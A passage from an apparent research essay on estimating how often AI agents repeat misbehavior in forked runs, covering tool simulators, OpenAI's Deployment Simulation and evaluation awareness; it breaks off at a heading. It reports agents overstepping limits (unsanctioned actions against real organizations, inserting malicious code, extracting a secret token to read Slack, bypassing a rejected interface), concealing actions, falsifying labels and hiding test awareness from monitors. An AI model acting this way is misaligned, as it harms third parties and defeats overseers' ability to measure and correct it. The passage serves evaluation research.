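A hundred continuations run on live services may email the same customer a hundred times or place the same order a hundred times. If the first continuation deletes a record, the other 99 can't find it, so a behavior that every continuation would have shown might appear in only one. Researchers have several ways to prevent side effects, and each changes the estimate differently.

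A test account lets the agent work on the real service with invented customers and money. Its writes succeed, so it can complete actions that take several steps. But a new account usually lacks the old emails, forgotten credentials and colleagues who reply that a real one would have. Unless researchers copy such material into the account, the experiment will underestimate any behavior that begins with the agent finding it. Each continuation also needs its own account or a full reset.

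With **read-only access**, the service accepts requests for information and rejects all changes. This prevents most harm but hides every behavior that depends on a write succeeding. Suppose that with full access, 20 of 100 continuations would create an unauthorized account, and 12 of those would later delete the record of it. With read-only access, researchers would still see the 20 attempts to create an account, but they would measure a cover-up rate of zero instead of 12%.

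The rejections can raise a rate, as can the errors that a cassette returns for misses. Reading can also have side effects. Opening a message may mark it as read, and read requests appear in access logs that later continuations might see. Researchers can also give read-only access to a language model that writes the tool responses, so that it can draw on current facts.

**Intercepted writes.** The software blocks each change before it reaches the service and reports success to the agent. The agent meets no artificial refusal, and the researchers see what it tried to do. As with a write replayed from a cassette, problems start when the agent looks for the result and finds nothing. The software can avoid this by adding the intercepted changes to later responses, which is easy for a list of accounts but much harder for a search index. It can't supply another person's reaction. If the agent writes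 to a colleague who would have answered within minutes, no reply arrives, and the experiment overestimates how often the agent does the things it does after being ignored.

### Archived pages and self-hosted copies

When an agent only needs to read the web, researchers can give it a dated copy. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) did this for engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Agents could search and read a snapshot of the web from 1 October 2026 but had no other network access. The snapshot lets every model read the same pages whenever it is tested. Cole and colleagues note that it does not control search rankings or what a model already knows.

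The date of the snapshot determines which biases remain in a forked run. A snapshot from before the original run contains none of its traces, but it lacks any page that appeared between the snapshot and the run. A later snapshot includes those pages and perhaps the traces. In either case, the search engine may rank the archived pages differently than it would have for the original agent, so a continuation may open a different page first. A page the archive never saved causes the same problem as a miss in a cassette.

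A self-hosted website can also respond to logins, forms and purchases. WebArena, one of the benchmarks that *WebForge* reviews, has 812 tasks on four such sites. Each continuation can start from the same state, and nothing it does affects anyone outside the experiment. However, the copy's accuracy depends on what its builders can reproduce. *TimeWarp* (2026) recreated several historical versions of well-known types of website, using pages from the Internet Archive. The archive had no individual Wikipedia articles from 2001, so the builders inferred the article layout from the main page. They also chose a search method for each site, because an encyclopedia's search works differently from a shop's.

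These choices can change which page an agent sees first, and therefore what it does next. To measure the effect, researchers could run the same harmless forks on the copy and the live site on the day they make the copy, so that drift could not explain a difference between the two rates.

### Live execution of harmful behavior

To estimate the rate of a behavior, researchers have to let it occur. With $n$ continuations and a true rate $\theta$, the expected number of occurrences is $n\theta$. The half-width of the approximate 95% interval, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

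$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-\theta}{n\theta}}.$$

Researchers need about 15 occurrences of a rare behavior to estimate its rate to within half of its value, however rare it is. That takes about 1,500 continuations at a rate of 1% and about 154,000 at a rate of 0.01%, and on live services all 15 or so occurrences are real incidents. That may be acceptable for duplicate emails but not for attacks on another company, and the most harmful behaviors are usually the ones whose rates people most need to know.

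Stopping at the first incident limits the harm but biases the estimated incident rate upward. If the first incident occurs in continuation $N$, the natural estimate is $1/N$, which averages $-\theta\ln\theta/(1-\theta)$ when the true rate is $\theta$. For a true rate of 5%, the average estimate is about 16%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, encountered harmful behavior on the live internet in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a simulated hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and it had turned off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected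 it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These counts amount to 21% and 3% of runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol likewise reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. At least that action could not have happened in the same way in a clean environment. Some task prompts were also misconfigured, so agents wrongly believed they had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it.

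Live re-execution would be a poor way to find out how often the agents would do this again. It would expose the same people to the same attempts, and it would not recreate the original situation, because AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agents left behind and notified the users the agents contacted. Blocking all writes would be safer but would hide part of the behavior. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. If writes were blocked, the agent's first post would never appear, so nobody could challenge it and the agent would have nothing to edit.

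Counting attempts is safer because researchers can end a continuation before the harmful call leaves the machine, but only if the software detects the call in time. AISI's general security monitoring detected the July activity only after it had reached the internet. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block such actions during a run. It will also require evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

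## Tool responses written by a language model

A language model can answer every call an agent makes, including calls that no log contains, so it avoids a cassette's misses. It also avoids the harm that live execution can cause, because it only simulates actions such as sending an email. But it makes up its responses, and they usually look plausible, so researchers may not notice when one is wrong.

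Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, an early system of this kind, in 2023, and Williams and colleagues cite it as a basis for OpenAI's simulator. Users described a tool in writing and GPT-4 wrote its responses to an agent's calls, so nobody had to build the tool or risk damage with a real one. In an adversarial version, GPT-4 also set up situations in which the agent was likely to cause harm. This is a good way to discover what an agent might do, but the share of harmful runs depends on how many dangerous situations the simulator creates. To estimate a recurrence rate, researchers need a simulator that returns each kind of response about as often as the real tool would.

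### How a simulator answers one call

A tool simulator consists of a language model and the software that prepares its prompt and checks its response. The prompt usually contains a description of the tool, the call with its arguments, the earlier calls and responses, and some record of the current state. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, describe a simulator in which an agent can rehearse a task before carrying it out with real tools. If the agent in the notification case asked for access to the administration interface, Gecko's procedure would go roughly as follows:

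1. Fixed rules check the form of the call: whether the tool exists, whether all required arguments are there and whether each has the right type. If not, the agent receives an error.
2. A language model checks what the rules can't express. If the tool expects an account number and the agent has supplied a person's name, the agent again receives an error.
3. A language model writes the response in the tool's format, for example a message approving the request.
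4. A language model updates a short written summary of the state, which now says that the agent's account has access.
5. The summary goes into the prompt for the next call. If the agent repeats the request that failed at step 21, it gets the list of senders, where a cassette would return the old refusal.

*SynthTools* (2025) keeps the state as data attached to the task. In its example, a flight-booking tool should issue a ticket if the data still contain a matching seat, and otherwise report that no seat is available. In a forked run, researchers have to fill in the initial state from the log, which rarely contains everything the simulator will need.

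Zhang and colleagues measured how much each part of Gecko contributes. The fixed rules caught every error of form. Language models caught between 63% and 71% of the errors of meaning, so about a third of those faulty calls received an invented response where a real service might have rejected them. An agent based on GPT-4o solved 72% of multi-step tasks after rehearsing in Gecko. It solved 70.5% when Gecko didn't check arguments and 68% when Gecko didn't track the state. When they replaced all the parts with one long prompt, the agent solved 58%, fewer than the 61% it solved without rehearsing.

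### How closely the responses match real ones

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, fine-tuned a small open model to simulate tools, using about 95,000 pairs of real requests and responses from more than 7,000 public web services. Most simulators prompt a general model instead. Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on 300 real calls to services absent from the training data. GPT-4o rated each simulated response from 1 to 10 for how well it followed the documentation and the request. They also used BLEU, which scores overlap in wording with the real response from 0 to 100.

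| Simulator | Rating, successful calls | Rating, failed calls | BLEU, successful calls | BLEU, failed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 5.93 | 2.06 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| o1-preview with a prompt | 7.67 | 1.81 | 19.2 | 8.4 |
| MirrorAPI | 6.86 | 8.28 | 35.6 | 89.9 |

The prompted models were tolerable at simulating calls that had really succeeded but bad at simulating calls that had failed. They probably often invented data where the real service had returned an error, because documentation mostly describes what a tool does when it works.

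These prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better when given more information. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models from around early 2026 each tool's source code and the exact state before each call. On 20 failed calls, six of the seven reproduced the real response word for word 80% to 95% of the time. The seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so only 15% of the time, because it usually returned the error message without the structure around it. Researchers who have a tool's code should therefore include it in the prompt, though they often won't have it for a company's internal services.

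MirrorAPI's high scores on failed calls cover only calls that failed because of missing or incorrect arguments. Guo and colleagues kept about 10,000 of these in the training data and removed other failures, such as temporary outages.

Guo and colleagues also compared whole runs on 158 tasks. Agents succeeded about as often with MirrorAPI as with the real services, but clearly less often when GPT-4o simulated the tools. This may be because an invented response can lack the fact the agent needs to finish, although a simulator that rarely returns errors should otherwise make tasks easier. The comparison doesn't cover outages, because they had dropped every task in which a real service was unavailable.

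Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect with Gecko. They had a language model judge whether an agent's solutions had succeeded, based on either real or simulated tool responses. With simulated responses, it recognized fewer of the successes (91.3%, compared with 96.7% for real responses) but the same share of the failures (87.5%). They don't recommend Gecko as a replacement for tools that depend on hidden databases or fast-changing data. In their tests on airline and retail tasks, they sent read requests to the benchmark's real databases and simulated only the calls that would change something.

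Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) use no real environment in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. In one version of their system, Simia, the simulator receives the task's rules, the conversation so far and a reference conversation. It reuses a related result from the reference conversation if there is one, and otherwise invents a reasonable one. In one example, an agent asks for a customer's profile that isn't in the reference conversation, so the simulator infers what it can from a reservation and fills in the remaining fields with plausible data. For office tasks, the simulator also receives the task's test data.

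Invented profiles may be good enough for teaching an agent to use a tool, but they are risky in a forked run, where one invented detail may determine what the agent does. Li and colleagues judge their simulator by the scores of agents trained in it, and those scores can rise even if the responses are unrealistic. An agent trained in the simulation solved 64.7% of office tasks involving two applications, while one trained in the real environment solved 60.8%. In the case they examine, the real software returned a short, fixed failure message, while the simulator returned an explanation that the proposed time overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its mistake and earned its reward. The extra detail is useful in training, but a simulator used to estimate a recurrence rate should return the short message.

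### Errors that raise or lower the rate

**Invented success** removes the obstacle that would prompt a workaround. If the simulated interface returns the list of senders when the agent in the notification case tries a second time, the agent has no reason to use the token, and the estimated rate of workarounds falls. Invented success raises the estimated rate of behaviors that depend on a call succeeding. If the simulator accepts a token that the real interface would reject, the agent gains access it would never have had, and the estimate includes whatever it does next.

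Some simulators deliberately lean in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues' Firefly simulator returns errors for unfamiliar calls, and these bias the rate in the same way as a cassette's errors. The responses it does invent are short, with a median of 83 characters, and fewer than 1% of the structured ones have formatting errors, so correct formatting is weak evidence that a response is accurate.

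**Missing faults** usually lower the rate. Real services time out, drop connections and run out of quota, and Williams and colleagues write that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator doesn't reproduce connection problems. In another test, being able to back up and try a different route after a failed call helped agents less than expected. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because fewer calls failed in the simulation.

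Researchers can add the faults back. The simulated services in *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, can inject errors with a set probability. But real faults tend to come in clusters, so matching their average rate is not enough. If 2% of calls fail independently, about 64% of runs with fifty calls contain at least one failure. If the same 2% comes from outages that last for a whole run, every call fails in 2% of runs and none fail in the rest. An agent that tolerates a single timeout may look for a way around a service that never responds.

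The wording of an error matters too. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. A simulator given only the documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes. An agent that reads "request failed" may try again, while one that reads a code meaning "permission denied" learns that it isn't allowed to proceed. This can affect a misbehavior rate, because using a token after a clear refusal is different from using it after an unexplained failure.

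**Contradictions between calls** arise when the simulator loses track of what has changed. Liu and colleagues tested this by having each model write both the response to a call and the list of changes the call makes to the stored data. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the seven models, were:

| Changes the call makes | Response exactly right | Resulting state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
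| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

For calls that make three to six changes, the response was right in 76.5% of cases and the state in 8.5%. So in at least 68% of cases, the model returned the right response but recorded the wrong state. The error doesn't show until the agent later asks about something the simulator recorded incorrectly. These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because some changes include the time of the call, which the model may have had no way to know, and because Liu and colleagues had the models respond without reasoning first. A small model they trained for the task got the state right more often than any of the seven models.

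The direction of this bias is hard to predict. An agent that creates an account and then can't find it may create another, conclude that someone has interfered, or suspect that the environment is fake.

**Hints** are details that point toward the behavior or warn against it. They are most likely when the simulator's prompt mentions what the researchers are looking for. If the prompt says the experiment is about misuse of credentials, the simulator may add a file called `admin_token_backup` to a folder, which would raise the rate of misuse, or a wiki page that forbids borrowing tokens, which would lower it. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the behavior out of the prompt, although the logged messages may make it obvious anyway.

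Hints can also simply be too helpful, like the remark about the lunch break. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026), which trains small models to recover from failed calls, has a judge rate whether simulated error messages reveal the correct answer. The content of these messages affects training results. The smallest model averaged 20.4% accuracy after training with error-specific messages and 17.8% with generic ones.

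### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI uses simulated tool responses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post from June, introduces the method, which Williams and colleagues describe in more detail:

1. Researchers take a representative sample of real conversations with an earlier model. They keep each one up to a chosen user message and remove everything after it.
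2. The new model writes the next turn. In a chat this is typically a single reply. In coding work, a turn lasts until the agent reports back to the user, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls.
3. During that turn, a simulator answers the tool calls.
4. A grader, which is another language model, labels the turn for each kind of misbehavior. The share of turns with a given label is the forecast.
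5. After the release, researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Deployment Simulation uses the chosen user message as the fork point and draws one continuation from each of many forks. It therefore estimates how often a behavior occurs across ordinary work, but can't give the recurrence rate for any particular situation. A study of one notable act would instead draw many continuations from the same fork. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

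Forecasts for ordinary chat had their largest errors where the simulated environment differed from the real one, and coding agents depend on their environment much more than chat does. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original trajectories. In the test, GPT-5.5 produced the new turns, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tool responses with the help of four aids.

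Giving the simulator the original rollout (the rest of the logged trajectory after the fork) lets it return the same result for an identical call and adapt a real result for a similar one. It also lets the simulator reproduce faults from the original run, such as a brief service outage.

A container holds the code at the right commit, along with untracked files. If a command doesn't need the network or other outside state, the simulator can run it in the container and return the real output.

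A searchable database of calls and responses from other conversations shows what each tool's responses normally look like, including the form of its errors.

Finally, read-only connections to network services let the simulator look up what a call would probably have returned, without changing anything.

In the notification case, the simulator could run a code search in the container, copy the refusal from the original rollout, and look up the interface's owner on the company's real wiki. If the agent messaged the owner, the simulator would still have to invent her reply.

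To test realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge, also GPT-5.4, the shared beginning of a conversation and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. The discriminator win rate, the share of pairs where the judge picked the simulated version, rose from 11.6% to 49.5% when the simulator had all the aids. Each aid they tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up.

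OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 redo its own work in the simulated environment. Because the agent is the same, any systematic difference between the simulated and real misbehavior rates must come from the environment. OpenAI describes the rates as "just about, within error bars" of each other. For researchers estimating a recurrence rate, this is stronger evidence than the win rate because it compares the quantity they want to know.

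### Astra and Sol on 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, applies the method to a newer pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model wrote a new final turn for the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A simulator that could run code in a reconstructed workspace produced the tool responses, and a monitor rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

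Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), so Astra's rate was 53% lower. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 30% to 69%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Flags at severity 1 or 2 occurred in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, although Astra received more flags for searching for credentials. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which is reserved for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

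One of the flagged turns closely resembles the notification case. A user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked through a running service's settings, found its secret token and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without permission to extract the token. In another case, a user wanted fake accounts for testing. After the normal interface rejected its request, Astra wrote the accounts directly into the database. If the simulator wrote that rejection, the flag depends on whether the real interface would also have rejected the request.

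Such errors affect a comparison of two models less than they affect either model's rate. If the simulator left out half of the refusals that lead to severe misbehavior, both counts might fall by about half, and the reduction would stay at 53%. This holds only if the same situations trigger misbehavior in both models. In another of OpenAI's tests, where agents met access errors and similar barriers, Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Sol's misbehavior may therefore depend more on refusals. If so, a simulator with too few refusals would hide more of Sol's flags than of Astra's, and the real gap would be larger than the measured one.

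The simulated turns had a win rate of 42.6% against the originals, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. This rate is further from 50% than the earlier 49.5%, but the judge and the agent had also changed, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the simulator got worse.

### What a judge can miss

A win rate of 50% means that one judge, with one prompt, could not tell the simulated trajectories from the real ones on average. For this to limit the bias in a misbehavior rate, the judge would have to be as good as possible. Let $W^*$ be the win rate that the best possible judge would leave the simulator. For the same agent in both environments,

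$$\left|\theta_P - \theta_{\hat P}\right| \le 1 - 2W^*.$$

If the behavior is more common in real trajectories, a judge can pick whichever trajectory shows it and guess when both or neither do. The simulator's win rate against this judge is 50% minus half the difference between the behavior's real and simulated rates. If the behavior is more common in the simulation, the judge can pick the trajectory without it, and the result is the same. The best possible judge does at least as well, which gives the formula.

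Even if the best possible judge gave the simulator a win rate of 49.5%, the simulated rate could be off by one percentage point, which is more than seven times Sol's rate of severe flags. At a win rate of 42.6%, it could be off by almost 15 points. A weaker judge gives the simulator a higher win rate than the best judge would, so if these win rates came from a weaker judge, the errors could be even larger.

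An invented example shows how this could happen. In 1% of real trajectories, the agent runs into an unexpected permission error, and it works around the error in a tenth of those cases, so the true rate of the workaround is 0.1%. A simulator that never returns this error but is otherwise perfect gives a rate of zero. A perfect judge can recognize the real trajectory only in the 1% of pairs where the error appears, and has to guess in the rest, so the simulator's win rate is 49.5%.

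A real judge also misses some flaws. In the Codex test, GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it could easily overlook the same flaws when judging a response as when writing it. Williams and colleagues also used agents to tune the two prompts over eight rounds, alternately improving the simulator and strengthening the judge. This removes flaws that the judge can learn to spot but leaves those that neither prompt addresses. A judge based on a different model, with a prompt written by people who had not worked on the simulator, would be a harder test.

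An average near 50% can also hide errors that cancel out. If the judge picks the simulated version in 70% of pairs about code and 30% of pairs about remote services, the overall win rate may be 50% even though the judge can tell the two versions apart in both groups. Researchers should report the win rate separately for each kind of tool and for trajectories that contain a refusal or a fault.

In the Codex test, the real turns also came from a different agent, GPT-5.4, than the simulated ones, which came from GPT-5.5, so the judge was comparing agents as well as environments. If GPT-5.5's work looked unlike the earlier part of the conversation, the win rate would understate the quality of the tool responses. If its work looked more competent, and the judge took competence as a sign that the turns were real, the win rate would overstate that quality. Using the same agent for both sets of turns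 would remove this problem.

Researchers can measure how often a judge fails to notice important errors in simulated responses, such as a success where the real tool returned a refusal. They could take real trajectories that contain a refusal and have the simulator replace it with a success and continue the run from there. They would then check whether the judge picks the original over the altered version. If the judge misses most of these changes, a good win rate is little evidence that the simulator returns refusals when it should.

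An agent can make further calls to check anything that looks odd, which a judge reading a finished trajectory cannot do. AISI tested Astra with tools simulated by other language models, and OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation.

### The pull of the original rollout

Giving the simulator the original rollout makes its responses more realistic, but also reveals how the logged run ended. In the notification case, the rollout contains the folder listing, the file with the token and the successful request. Suppose that in a continuation the agent searches the wiki for the interface's owner. Because the rollout shows that the token was in the deployment folder, the simulator may mention that folder in the wiki page it writes, and so lead the agent to the token.

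The pull toward the logged path can occur even if the simulator never reveals anything. Responses along that path are copies of real ones, with real names and useful details, while responses elsewhere are invented and may be vague. If the search for the owner returns a page with no contact details, but the deployment folder returns a real listing, the agent has a good reason to go back to the folder.

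A simple model shows how this affects the estimate. Let a share $\lambda$ of continuations end as the log did because of the pull, while the rest behave as they would without it. With $B_{\log}$ equal to 1 if the log shows the behavior and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is

$$\lambda B_{\log} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\hat P}.$$

When researchers fork a run because it contains a notable act, $B_{\log} = 1$. If the rate without the pull is 30% and $\lambda$ is 0.2, they will measure 44%. If they fork a run in which the agent behaved well, the same pull lowers the estimate to 24%.

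When the logs are a representative sample from the same model, the average of $B_{\log}$ is the model's true rate, so the pull instead moves the estimate toward the right answer. If the true rate is 0.1% and a poor simulator would give 0.05% without the original rollouts, a pull of one half raises the estimate to 0.075% and halves the error. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 used such a sample of GPT-5.4's own work, so some of the agreement between the simulated and real rates could come from the original rollouts. A simulator that did well on this test could therefore do worse with a new model. If the new model's true rate is 0.2% and the old one's is 0.1%, the same pull gives 0.15% even when the simulator is otherwise perfect.

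Williams and colleagues point out that the original rollout is less useful once the paths differ, because the simulator has fewer identical calls to copy and fewer similar ones to adapt. It therefore has to invent more of its responses. The rollout is least useful for continuations that explore what the original agent never tried, which are also the ones where accurate responses matter most. In the notification case, these include those where the agent asks for permission.

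Lu and colleagues' simulator has a similar preference built in. When it searches for recorded calls like the new one, it puts those from the task's reference solution first. Some tools return something different each time, and the correct answer to a task comes from one particular response, so this ordering lets the agent still reach that answer. In a forked run, however, it would favor the path that the original agent took.

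Researchers can estimate how strongly the original rollout pulls the simulator toward the logged outcome by running the same forks with and without it, while keeping the other aids. If including the rollout raises the rate of the behavior for logs that show it and lowers the rate for logs that don't, the simulator is probably drawing continuations toward the logged outcome. The rollout also supplies real refusals and faults, which can change the rate on their own, so it is useful to run a third version in which the simulator is given the logged calls and responses only up to the last one that the continuation has repeated. The simulator can then reproduce a refusal that both runs encountered, but its prompt no longer includes the later discovery of the token.

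## Agents that notice the simulation

A simulated response can get every relevant fact right and still change what the agent does. Suppose the agent in the notification case asks the interface's owner for access. The simulator writes a refusal, as the real owner would have. But the reply arrives within a second, runs to four tidy paragraphs and addresses a worry the agent had mentioned only in its private reasoning. The agent concludes that someone is testing it, reports the refusal to the user and doesn't take the token. It might have taken the token if a person had written the same refusal.

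Evaluation awareness is an agent's belief, or stated suspicion, that someone is testing it. An otherwise harmless error in a simulated response can matter if it makes the agent suspicious. For example, impossible timestamps in a server log don't affect an agent that only needs the error message, unless they convince it that the server is fake. The agent may then doubt accurate responses too, so one bad response can affect the rest of the continuation. A cassette that returns an error for every new call can also arouse suspicion, as can a restored machine on which nothing has happened for a month.

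### How suspicion changes the measured rate

Suppose a share $a$ of continuations become suspicious. If $\theta_u$ is the rate of the behavior in unsuspecting continuations and $\theta_s$ is the rate in suspicious ones, the measured rate is

$$\theta_{\hat P} = (1-a)\,\theta_u + a\,\theta_s.$$

In OpenAI's coding simulation with GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed suspicion in 9.6% of runs. If $a$ = 9.6%, unsuspecting agents misbehave 1% of the time, and suspicious agents never misbehave, the measured rate is 0.90%. Suspicion can also make agents behave worse, for example because they think their actions affect nobody. If suspicious agents misbehave 5% of the time, the measured rate is 1.38%.

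With these numbers, suspicion can lower the measured rate by at most a tenth, but could raise it to 10.5% if every suspicious agent misbehaved. Both limits assume that suspicious agents would otherwise have misbehaved as often as the rest. Suspicion can hide much more if it arises mostly in the situations where agents would misbehave. Suppose that 10% of continuations run into a refusal, and that an unsuspecting agent works around it a tenth of the time, for a true rate of 1%. If the simulator writes refusals so badly that 96% of the agents that receive one become suspicious and behave well, the measured rate falls to 0.04%, although the share of suspicious continuations is still 9.6%.

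Agents sometimes suspect a test during real work too. If a share $a_0$ of them would do so in the real environment, and the two rates are the same in both environments, the bias is

$$\theta_{\hat P} - \theta_P = (a - a_0)(\theta_s - \theta_u).$$

A simulation therefore has to cause about as much suspicion as the real environment would, and in the same situations.

### Simulated chats

Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's real chats with simulated ones and with its runs on traditional evaluations. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. A monitor searched the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before responding) for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for metagaming, or reasoning about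 how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

| Measure | Real chats | Simulated chats | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

Simulated chats were no more suspicious than real ones on any of these measures. The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Simulated chats have few such cues because they start from real users' messages. The real chats it misclassified as evaluations came largely from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

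This is encouraging for simulations that start from real conversations, but it is weaker evidence about simulated tools. A coding agent reads far more simulated material than a chat model does, and any one tool response could reveal the simulation.

### Astra's coding simulation

On the 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI used to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. Both models ran the same tasks in the same kind of simulator, so the difference between them probably comes from what each model notices or writes down. The gap between Astra and the original traffic is harder to interpret because several models produced that traffic, and Astra might express suspicion more often than those models in real work too. Measuring Astra's rate in its own real coding traffic would show how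 much the simulator adds.

OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% win rate for simulated runs more informative than this comparison. But that rate measures whether a reader can pick out the simulated run when shown it side by side with a real one, which is a different task from an agent noticing a fake response while it works.

OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in production and in the simulation, which adds to its confidence in the method. This suggests that the simulation doesn't make models think much more about graders and monitors. But an agent can notice that a server is fake without thinking about a grade, so agents could still spot bad tool responses at different rates in the two settings.

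In its other check, OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model had voiced awareness of being tested. Astra received about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol on these tasks, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. If the difference came from runs in which Astra said it suspected a test, excluding them should have narrowed the gap, but it widened slightly. Across all tasks, Astra had 39 fewer severe flags than Sol. For stated suspicion to explain the whole difference, Astra would have had to receive 39 more severe flags in its roughly 5,200 suspicious runs if it had not suspected a test. That would be a rate of 0.75%, about twelve times its overall rate, which is plausible only if suspicion arises mostly in the situations where Astra is most likely to misbehave.

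But removing suspicious runs can bias the estimate, because suspicion arises after the fork and may depend on what the agent encounters there. Suppose again that 10% of runs contain a refusal and the agent bypasses a tenth of those refusals. Suppose also that half of the agents that receive a refusal, and no others, voice suspicion but behave no differently as a result. Counting every run gives the correct bypass rate of 1%. Removing the suspicious runs leaves 95 of every 100, only 5 of which contain a refusal, and the rate falls to 0.53%.

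Comparing two models on the same tasks may cancel part of this error, but Astra voiced suspicion more than three times as often as Sol, so most tasks were removed because of Astra's reactions. The 57% therefore comes mostly from tasks where Astra voiced no suspicion, and these may contain fewer faults and refusals than ordinary coding work.

### Suspicion that the model doesn't write down

The filter also keeps every run in which the model suspected a test but didn't write it down, so stated awareness is a lower bound on actual awareness, apart from mistakes by the monitor. The gap could be large for GPT-5.2. When asked, it classified every run from a set of reward-hacking tests, which tempt it to cheat for a better score, as an evaluation. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in only 1.2% of those runs. The true level of awareness could be anywhere between these figures, because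 a model that can recognize a test when asked may not have thought about it while working.

Training can change what a model writes down. In a March 2026 post on metagaming, OpenAI tracked an earlier model, o3, from a late stage of training to release. In a test that pushed the model to falsify a log, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, while misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned to keep its thoughts about the grader out of its reasoning.

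The same post has evidence that awareness doesn't always improve behavior. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misbehavior from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model can also recognize an alignment test but misjudge what it rewards, for instance by concluding that the grader wants it to follow a dangerous instruction.

Critics of OpenAI's evidence argue, with some grounds, that Astra may be hiding much of its awareness. OpenAI found that Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could, and that it has more control over the reasoning it does write. Telling it about a monitor sometimes makes it write much less. Critics also point out that Astra improved most on tests resembling known incidents. In one of these tests, models were given extremely hard hacking tasks and were not supposed to attack a planted server.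 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that server in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In simulated workplace software, Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.4%, compared with Sol's 18.8%. When both models had a policy explaining when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol.

One would expect this pattern from a model that behaves best when a test is easy to recognize. It would also result from training that corrected particular faults without changing the model's general tendencies, the explanation some critics prefer. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target the planted-server test, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions. The workplace tasks may also involve more honest mistakes, since OpenAI deliberately gave them ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions.

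Some of the numbers in this criticism are wrong. In a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, compared with 0.17% of runs for Astra. One critic gives Sol's rate as 0.36%, which makes the gap twofold instead of about 200-fold. Sol's rate of minor flags in the coding simulation was about 43% higher than Astra's, but the same critic describes the flags as almost equally common for the two models.

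The corrected figures are more favorable to Astra, but they don't resolve the objection about awareness. Apollo found stated awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. But the argument about hidden awareness is hard to refute by reading transcripts, since its supporters can treat frequent mentions of a test as awareness and infrequent mentions as concealment. Experiments that vary how real the environment looks and measure what the model does are more useful because they don't depend on what it writes.

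### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

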